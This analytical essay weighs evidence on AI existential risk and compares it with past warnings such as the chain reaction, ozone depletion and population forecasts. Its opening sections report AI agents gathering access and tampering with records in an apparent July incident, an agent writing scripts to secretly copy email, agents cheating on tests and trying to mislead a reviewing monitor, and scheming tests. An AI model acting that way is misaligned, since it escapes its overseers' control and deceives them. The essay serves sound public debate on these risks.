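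Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. In two of their comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap, so it reduced the problem without eliminating it. If a model gives the honest answer 60% of the time, closing a quarter of the gap would raise that to 70%.

The experiment most relevant to the future used a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after its full training, scored 72%. If this works with later models, people might not have to correct a superintelligence unaided, because each generation could help to correct the next.

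The study is good evidence against the view that misaligned behaviour is too deep-seated for training to correct. It should lower estimates of how often known faults will survive in finished systems. It provides much less evidence about faults that nobody has yet described, because the agents need a test to work against. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last when a model is then trained at length on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI saw cheating increase.

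The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. The monitors caught these attempts, and none of them became a result in the paper. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to cheat might manipulate the tests.

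### Developers' own ratings

AI companies also publish their own assessments. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's view that Claude Fable 5, its most capable widely available model, posed "very low alignment risk". It reported no new worrying properties in Opus 5. In September, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty" after the recent disclosures about models' behavior in hacking tests.

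A low rating is some evidence that training works, since Anthropic can examine its models more closely than anyone else can. But a model may pose little risk because it has good goals, because it cannot do much damage, or because people watch it closely. Only good goals would count against the premise about training. Anthropic also has an interest in the ratings. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that do AI research, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. Among other things, METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and poorly framed questions. The ratings therefore justify a small move towards optimism about present models, and a smaller one since September.

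### How fast AI is improving

In November METR updated its measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, adding longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to 400, or ten working weeks, and reach about two working years after two years.

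The models did much worse at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. This matters for Chen and colleagues' result too, because their agents succeeded with tests that people had chosen and checked.

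Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such measurements greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Testers prefer tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and real work is messier. According to data on internal use at OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks there. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied. Naam has hardly any comparable data from Anthropic. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because AI may improve very quickly at well-defined problems and more slowly at the rest of a researcher's job.

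Another METR study, also from November, examined whether AI is already speeding up its own development at Anthropic. Its main estimate, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi, is that abilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably comes from AI doing research. Two years of progress at the old pace would take about 18 months at the low end of that range and eight months at the high end.

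Zvi thinks the result could mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, is less than a year away. The estimate does not establish this, because a one-time doubling of speed would make everything happen sooner, but runaway progress requires the speed to keep rising. METR saw no obstacle to such a rise, but outsiders cannot check the analysis of possible obstacles because Anthropic redacted it.

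These findings make an early superintelligence more likely than it looked a year ago, though Naam's data give reason to distrust simple extrapolation. The findings do not show that such a system would have bad goals. But faster progress leaves less time to correct bad goals, and Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days at a time, which would make each attempt to correct them slow, while progress in ability is easier to measure.

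### Why the findings persuade neither side

The computer scientist Stuart Russell regards the July incident as an early case of what he has long warned about. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", and that the same could easily happen in financial markets. To people who share his view, the details fit because the agents had a narrow aim and gathered access, worked together and tampered with records to achieve it.

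Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task, which is evidence against LeCun's claim that the agents did what their operators had asked. His claim that leaky sandboxes were to blame is stronger, because OpenAI had left off protections that it uses elsewhere. An engineer could accept both August reports in full and conclude that OpenAI needs better isolation and monitoring, and a test without impossible questions.

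Both sides can reasonably keep their positions. Suppose a sceptic gives a 2% probability to the claim that serious misalignment will persist in far more capable systems, and a worried colleague gives it 60%. Both think an incident like July's was one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to 3% and the colleague to 69%. An observation would move the sceptic much further only if it were much more likely with the claim true than with it false.

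One such observation could come from a thorough search for causes. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The engineering view would be much stronger if OpenAI removed the cause and later, more capable models stayed within their limits in similar tests, but weaker if each repair were followed by a different fault.

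There may already be one example of the second pattern. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads. A single case with an uncertain cause is weak evidence, but a series of such cases would be stronger evidence.

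Researchers could also repeat *SchemeArena*'s tests on each new generation of models without giving them a long-term goal. If scheming became more common as models became more capable, that would support the people who fear that agents will come to scheme unprompted. A fall towards zero would support the sceptics, provided that the models could not tell they were being tested. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being tested for this reason.

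Even a long run of good test results would not settle whether a superintelligence would be safe. If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases of the same kind. But Yudkowsky and Soares fear a different kind of case, in which a system could take power from humanity and keep it. Today's models cannot do that, so nobody can test whether they would. The alarming results are also limited as evidence, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have little in common with a superintelligence trained years from now by other methods.

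## Past dangers judged before experts agreed

Nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would behave, but people have had to judge other new dangers before a decisive test was possible. Some of their warnings proved right and others badly wrong, which raises the question of whether anyone could have known at the time which were which.

### The chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds, because physicists were then splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

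Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. But if each neutron led on average to only 0.9 new ones, 100 would become 90, then 81, and the reaction would die out. So the possibility of a bomb depended on this average, which physicists could measure for each element.

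Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and had the British Admiralty keep it secret. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and beryllium, an early favourite of his, did not work. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons split uranium.

Enrico Fermi, the leading authority on neutrons, still doubted that splitting uranium would release enough of them to sustain a chain reaction. As Szilard later told it, Fermi called this a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst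 and keeping the research secret from Germany.

Szilard and Fermi disagreed for only about two months, because an experiment could settle the question. In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons in New York, and Fermi's team and a French one got similar results. Fermi went on to build the first nuclear reactor, which started up in December 1942.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

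By then the bomb's designers also worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) traces this worry to Edward Teller, who suggested as early as 1942 that the heat of a fission bomb might fuse hydrogen in air and water into helium, releasing energy that could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, took it more seriously, and the novelist Pearl Buck later quoted him as calling it "the ultimate catastrophe". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints his further remark that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the risk.

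Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and the two wrote up their reasoning with Cloyd Marvin. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei would produce energy by colliding and reacting, while hot electrons would lose it as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Where they lacked measurements, Konopinski and his colleagues assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they collide. Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the air would still lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it produced. No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature.

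The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences lists this report under April 1946, and Inside Science also gives 1946, describing it as a summary of the calculations. Hackaday dates it earlier, to about six months before the first nuclear test of July 1945. The physicists had probably satisfied themselves before the test, but scientists outside the project could not have checked the written argument until afterwards.

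In a 1991 interview, which the Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown the fire to be "incredibly impossible". Konopinski and colleagues were more careful, and ended by calling further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bomb physicists could be wrong by more than the narrowest margin in that calculation, a factor of 1.6. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, two and a half times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. The atmospheric result was still safer than this comparison suggests, because Konopinski and colleagues had deliberately overstated the danger, the bombs then planned were far too small to start the fire, and in a large fireball the radiation would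 carry off extra energy that the factor of 1.6 leaves out.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a free oxygen atom. It can then react with another ozone molecule, and by repeating this cycle one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them.

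Manufacturers objected that nobody had shown CFCs destroying ozone in the atmosphere. But chemists could measure the speed of each reaction in a laboratory and send up balloons to look for the compounds the theory predicted. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, although scientists did not agree on the size of the danger. Between 1976 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences' estimates of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7% to about 16%, then fell to between 2% and 4%.

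In 1985 British researchers reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Molina and Rowland had not predicted this in 1974, and scientists disagreed about the cause. Some blamed chlorine, and others blamed changes in winds or in the sun. In September 1987, while scientists still disagreed, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. About two weeks later, scientists announced the first results of research flights over Antarctica, which pointed strongly to chlorine. Molina and Rowland had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone very quickly.

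Molina and Rowland were therefore right about the danger, but their account of how it would arrive was incomplete. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The estimate depends on what would have happened without that action, which nobody observed, but hardly anyone now disputes the chemistry behind it.

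### Two warnings that failed

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. World population was about 3.5 billion and growing by 2% a year, a rate at which it doubles in 35 years. It had doubled by 2011, so he was not far wrong about population growth, but he was wrong about food. He doubted that farmers could raise yields fast enough, though agronomists such as Norman Borlaug were already supplying them with better wheat. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, not hundreds of millions. Fear of overpopulation, which Ehrlich spread but did not start, also helped justify India's mass sterilisation campaign of 1975 to 1977, in which officials forced or pressured many people into operations.

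In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. The Guardian raised this failed forecast in its September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By nanotechnology he meant machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had designed such machines in detail, but only on paper. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that they could not work, partly because atoms would stick to the machinery handling them. Yudkowsky concluded at the time that people should hurry to build a superintelligence, which could control nanotechnology. Nobody has yet built a self-copying nanomachine.

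The forecast Yudkowsky made at 20 has a lot in common with his present one. It concerned sudden extinction by a technology that did not exist, and he was more confident in it than his general arguments justified. It would be unfair to make too much of the mistake, because he was young and has since changed his mind about a great deal. But the failure does not seem to have made him more cautious. Kraus recalls that on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". His record is a reason to discount his certainty and any dates he gives, but it has no bearing on premises that other people have tested, such as the unreliability of training.

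### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), written for the European Environment Agency, covers a much larger set of cases. From the literature and interviews, the researchers collected 88 dangers to health or the environment that somebody had called a false alarm, then checked each against later scientific reviews. The analysis was first published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

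A case counted as a false alarm if a government had regulated the supposed danger and there is now "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the regulated activity did not pose it. Only four cases qualified.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| There was an alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
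| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

One of the 28 real dangers is damage to the ozone layer, which a 1994 book dismissed. The four false alarms were about swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, the safety of irradiated food for those who eat it, and the return of a maize disease.

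Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They count only four in 88 cases, which is low, especially as most of the cases came from writers who wanted to show that regulators overreact. But the count is low largely because of the study's criteria. Harmlessness is very hard to prove, so cases tend to end up classed as uncertain. And the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, yet it does not count because no government stopped the vaccinations. That exclusion makes sense in a study of regulation, but not for someone who wants to know how often warnings are true. If all 32 uncertain cases and all 11 unregulated alarms were harmless, 47 of the 88 warnings would be false, or 53% instead of under 5%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, since some unregulated dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, did hurt people.

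In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that the 2007 study labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without demonstrating harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or statistical associations as causes. By such standards, he says, even a nonexistent risk can be classified as real. Toxicologists might also object that the study lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real danger. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they are confident that there are few genuine false alarms in regulation.

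The swine flu case is the most useful for the question of expert disagreement because the experts agreed. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base, one of whom died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. The specialists who met President Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after it had reached about 40 million people because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease, with 107 cases of the disease and six deaths reported by mid-December.

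Part of the case for vaccination was a theory that big epidemics come every eleven years, based on those of 1946, 1957 and 1968. Three dates are weak evidence for a cycle, and an eleven-year cycle would have put the next epidemic in 1979, but people expected it in 1977. In a British experiment with the virus, only four of six volunteers developed symptoms, all minor. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this.

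Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. It can be reasonable to act on a warning that turns out to be false. A government that acts on ten unrelated dangers, each 10% likely, should expect about nine not to happen.

### What the AI case has and lacks

Szilard, Konopinski, Molina and Rowland broke their claims into steps that others could check separately. They could also rely on theories that had passed tests elsewhere, such as the physics of how hot electrons radiate. Ehrlich's population arithmetic was just as easy to repeat, but his conclusion depended equally on an assumption about harvests that was already proving wrong. Drexler supplied calculations for his designs too, but nobody had built a working machine to check them against.

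Part of the mechanism in the AI argument can be checked. Researchers have seen training produce goals that nobody intended, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face collected access that was useless for their tasks. Nobody has been able to check whether such faults would survive in a far more capable system, or whether that system could take power permanently. Some readers expected the book to explain these steps and were disappointed. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of "premises that aren't fully explained", and an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the argument "completely abstract". A clearer book might answer some of these complaints, but it could not supply the missing measurements.

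AI researchers also have no tested theory that predicts a system's goals from its training, so nobody can calculate a safety margin as Konopinski and colleagues did. Repeating Carlsmith's multiplication gives 5.1%, but this checks only his arithmetic, because the six numbers he multiplied are his own judgements. Estimates of ozone loss also varied several-fold, but chemists knew which reaction rates to measure again to narrow the range.

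People who think AI is safe have no calculation to support their view either. LeCun may be right that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity, just as Rutherford was right about protons, but his point, like Rutherford's, may not apply to other methods.

By these standards, the AI argument most resembles Szilard's between 1934 and 1938, when he had a plausible mechanism with a part missing. A sceptic in 1936 could truthfully have said that nobody had found an element that would do what Szilard needed, but that changed about two years later. Yudkowsky's warning about nanotechnology also had a plausible mechanism with a part missing, and that part is still missing. The resemblance to Szilard's argument is a reason to take the AI argument seriously and look for the missing evidence, but it isn't enough to predict which of the two cases AI will follow.

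European law has a similar requirement for evidence. The precautionary principle allows governments to act against a serious threat before the science is certain, but some legal scholars think a claim should first pass an "epistemic threshold", a minimum level of evidence. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European laws and rulings and found that judges tended to ask for plausible evidence of a hazard, though the level of uncertainty that justifies precaution was poorly defined. The July incident would probably count as plausible evidence that AI agents can do harm their operators did not intend. It would be much harder to argue that the incident meets the threshold for a permanent loss of human control.

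### Why remembered cases give no base rate

People still repeat Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" because he was wrong. Scientists often dismiss bad ideas correctly, but hardly anyone records it. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings of disaster, of which 20 are true. If historians remember ten of the true warnings and ten of the 980 false ones, half of the remembered warnings will be true, although the real rate is 2%. A historian who collected only failed warnings could make the rate look like zero. We can therefore use past cases to learn what to look for in an argument, but not to estimate how often similar arguments are right.

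The lessons about mechanisms and calculations have a milder form of the same problem, since it is easy to find a pattern in a few cases when the outcomes are already known. A fairer test would list every serious warning that scientists are making this year, grade the evidence for each, and check decades later whether the grades predicted which warnings proved right. Warnings that people heeded would still be hard to judge. If governments had acted on CFCs early enough to prevent any visible damage, ozone loss might now look like a false alarm.

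In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an essayist for The American Conservative says that living through warnings of nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate catastrophe made him a little sceptical about AI, though his view is changing. His experience is fair evidence against people who predicted that the world would end in a particular year. It is much weaker evidence that the dangers were unreal, because a nuclear war with a 20% chance of happening probably would not have happened. The record is even less informative about extinction, because anyone alive to look back would find that humanity had survived every previous warning, however high the risk had been.

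## Whether any probability can be justified

The chance of an AI catastrophe can't be calculated from historical frequency. To convince a sceptic of a probability, a forecaster can point to how often similar things have happened, derive the probability from a model they both trust, or ask for trust based on a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

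### Frequencies and models

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the group whose past record is used to estimate the probability of a new event. The insurer could define the class by city or by age, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%.

With AI, the estimated probability depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which would give humanity roughly a one in 10,000 chance of dying out in any century. No earlier general-purpose technology, from steam power to the internet, has taken control away from humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But peoples who met invaders with far better weapons often lost control of their future, which suggests a high risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reject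 several classes that forecasters have tried, including the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, because they provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They concede that no event has a single correct reference class, and that AI extinction is only an extreme case of a general problem.

Asteroid impacts are the exception among dangers to humanity, because their probability can be calculated from observed frequencies and physics. Astronomers know of thousands of small impacts, and impacts become rarer with size in a regular way, so astronomers can extrapolate to find the frequency of impacts larger than any observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions about physics, then show how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. If nobody deflects the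 asteroid, the chance of that catastrophe is the chance of an impact at least that large.

Plentiful data on small disasters would not be enough to justify a probability of extinction without a law that connects them to large ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of terrorism. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that deaths follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent, which sets how quickly attacks become rarer as death tolls rise, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the years. Across seven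 orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. Large and small asteroids obey the same laws of motion, but no such law connects a car bombing to a plot to kill everyone.

For AI there is neither a long record nor a trusted theory. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by estimating how many computations a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method's assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and note that it does not address loss of control.

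A more modest use of theory is to check whether a proposed route to extinction is physically possible. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that did this. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but thought it plausible that AI could secretly make enough very potent greenhouse gases to do so. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks why an AI system that could secretly commandeer so much industry could not also build more warheads. The objection is fair, because RAND's kind of analysis can rule out a route only for an AI system with assumed abilities, and people disagree about those abilities.

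### What a record of skill can show

The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor were unimpressed by the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their numbers. One was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

We can trust someone's judgement without understanding it if they have often been right about similar things. But if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is just as different from anything forecasters have shown they can predict.

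They also argue that a forecasting record hides a tendency to exaggerate small risks. The logarithmic scoring rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and scores nearer zero are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores −0.01 and one who gave it one in a million scores −0.000001. The Brier rule, based on squared differences, separates them by only 0.0001. A forecaster who exaggerates small risks ten-thousandfold therefore loses almost nothing on each question.

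Their worked example has two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it reports a floor, ε, of 1% when the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, and the problem is to find how many forecasts are needed to be 95% confident that F would get the better score.

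F has an advantage over G only on events that fall below G's floor, a fraction ε of the total, here one in a hundred. On those events, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule, so averaged over all events it is of the order of ε² and ε³. Scores also vary by chance from event to event, with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a random error of about √(0.1/N). F's advantage can be detected only when this error is smaller than the advantage, which requires N to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule. When ε is 0.01, that means a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such a bias is "empirically undetectable".

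The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on giving F and G different events, which causes most of the luck in the comparison. If both answer the same questions, as participants in a tournament do, their scores are identical wherever the probability is above the floor, and the number of forecasts needed falls to the order of 1/ε² under either rule. The table compares the three cases for higher floors too. All the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and an exact calculation can give numbers about twenty times larger.

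| G's floor (ε) | Different questions, logarithmic rule (1/ε⁴) | Different questions, Brier rule (1/ε⁶) | Same questions, either rule (1/ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 30% | 120 | 1,400 | 11 |

Checking only a forecaster's lowest forecasts works even better. Suppose G has given 1% to 300 events whose true chance was one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none did, we would already have reason to suspect that 1% was too high. The same test would need about 30,000 events to tell one in 10,000 from one in a million, far more than any forecaster is likely to attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about the very smallest probabilities, but not about everything below 1%.

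Their example has little bearing on a dispute between 1% and 30%. Someone who gave each of 20 unrelated events a 30% chance would expect six of them to happen. If the true chance of each was 1%, almost certainly no more than one would. Many public arguments about AI are between numbers this far apart. A forecasting record still can't settle them, because someone who gives AI extinction a 30% chance may be accurate about elections, wars and oil prices without that skill carrying over to AI.

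### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high as well as unreliable. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and it is easy to go from there to believing it will change the world for the worse. People who worry about existential risk may also be more likely to take up forecasting. They also say that claiming a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community.

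They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can offset. Nobody has a precise estimate of AI risk, so they think it is rational for forecasters to report the upper part of the range they consider plausible.

This last reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The logarithmic rule rewards her for reporting the mean, 3.4%, although her median estimate is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the median might better match what people mean by a true belief. But suppose three urns contained red balls in those proportions. If she drew a ball from an urn chosen at random, her chance of drawing red would be 3.4%. The higher figure comes from counting the possibility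 that the danger is large, not from any inflation by the scoring rule.

Estimates could also be too low. titotal mentions normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present, and the ostrich effect, the tendency to avoid distressing information. Selection can also lower estimates, since people convinced that AI will kill everyone may refuse to build it, leaving less worried people in the field. Many people who build AI also have a financial motive to underestimate the risk, because they get rich if development goes ahead.

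Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such reasons but find them less persuasive. They deliberately leave them out because people who want restrictions rely on high estimates and so owe the justification. That may be a sound rule for deciding who has to make a case to the public, but not for estimating the size of the risk, because correcting for bias in only one direction leaves the estimate skewed by bias in the other. Nobody has measured how strong these biases are, though the AI Impacts data suggest that enthusiasm for the topic does not explain that survey's median.

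### Confident low estimates

If the evidence is too thin to support a probability of 10%, it is too thin to support one in a million. Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he would rank AI as an existential risk with the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow, though he does not rule it out completely. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host (not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan), does rule it out. He told Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the probability was "literally zero", because no single AI system could take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. Yet he gives a 5% chance that by 2050 everyone will have discarded their human body for a silicon one.

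His argument about markets may be a good reason for a low probability, but no argument about the economics of data centres can justify zero. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the later evidence, so he would have to keep it even if he saw AI systems taking over.

A very low estimate is also sensitive to the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose Kaplan had a theory that put the risk at one in a million, and he was 99% sure of it. If the risk would be 5% were the theory wrong, his overall estimate should be about 0.01 × 5%, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher than the theory's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's warning that this kind of error often dominates estimates of rare disasters. They use it to argue that forecasts must be guesses, since no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. The warning is at least as much of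 a problem for people who are sure that the risk is tiny.

Another way to test a low estimate is to spread it over Carlsmith's six premises. Suppose someone puts the risk at one in a million, but accepts that people can build powerful planning systems and will have strong incentives to do so. The last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, is true or nearly true by definition. The other three must then average about 1% each, given the ones before. That means being about 99% sure, for example, that safe systems won't be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. Some sceptics may have arguments that justify this much confidence, but they need to present them.

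Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know that the risk is tiny. They say that even the superforecasters' numbers may be vast overestimates, and by the same reasoning the numbers may be vast underestimates. They are less careful about policy, where they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The argument they promise to give later might answer this, because one can sometimes know that an action makes a danger worse without knowing how big the danger is, as with taking the batteries out of a smoke alarm. But their claim about restrictions needs the same kind of support that they demand from forecasters.

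### What a weak number is good for

Scott Alexander has defended probabilities for one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, and concede that estimates of AI extinction could in theory become reliable. Alexander also holds that made-up numbers can be better than none. As titotal explains the argument, someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so a guess adds information to a discussion. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

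titotal replies that Tanzania is an easy case. Most people know that the largest countries have about a billion people and that Tanzania is not a microstate, so even a bad guess can only be wrong by so much. A small probability has no such lower limit. In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts put the chance of human extinction in the next five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

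titotal thinks that some of this spread comes from people's efforts to be modest. Imagine asking a friend about the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He knows little about volcanoes and feels that 99% confidence would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, and his modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700. The form of the question matters too, as the "1 in X" experiment showed, and at least one of its two sets of answers must be wildly wrong.

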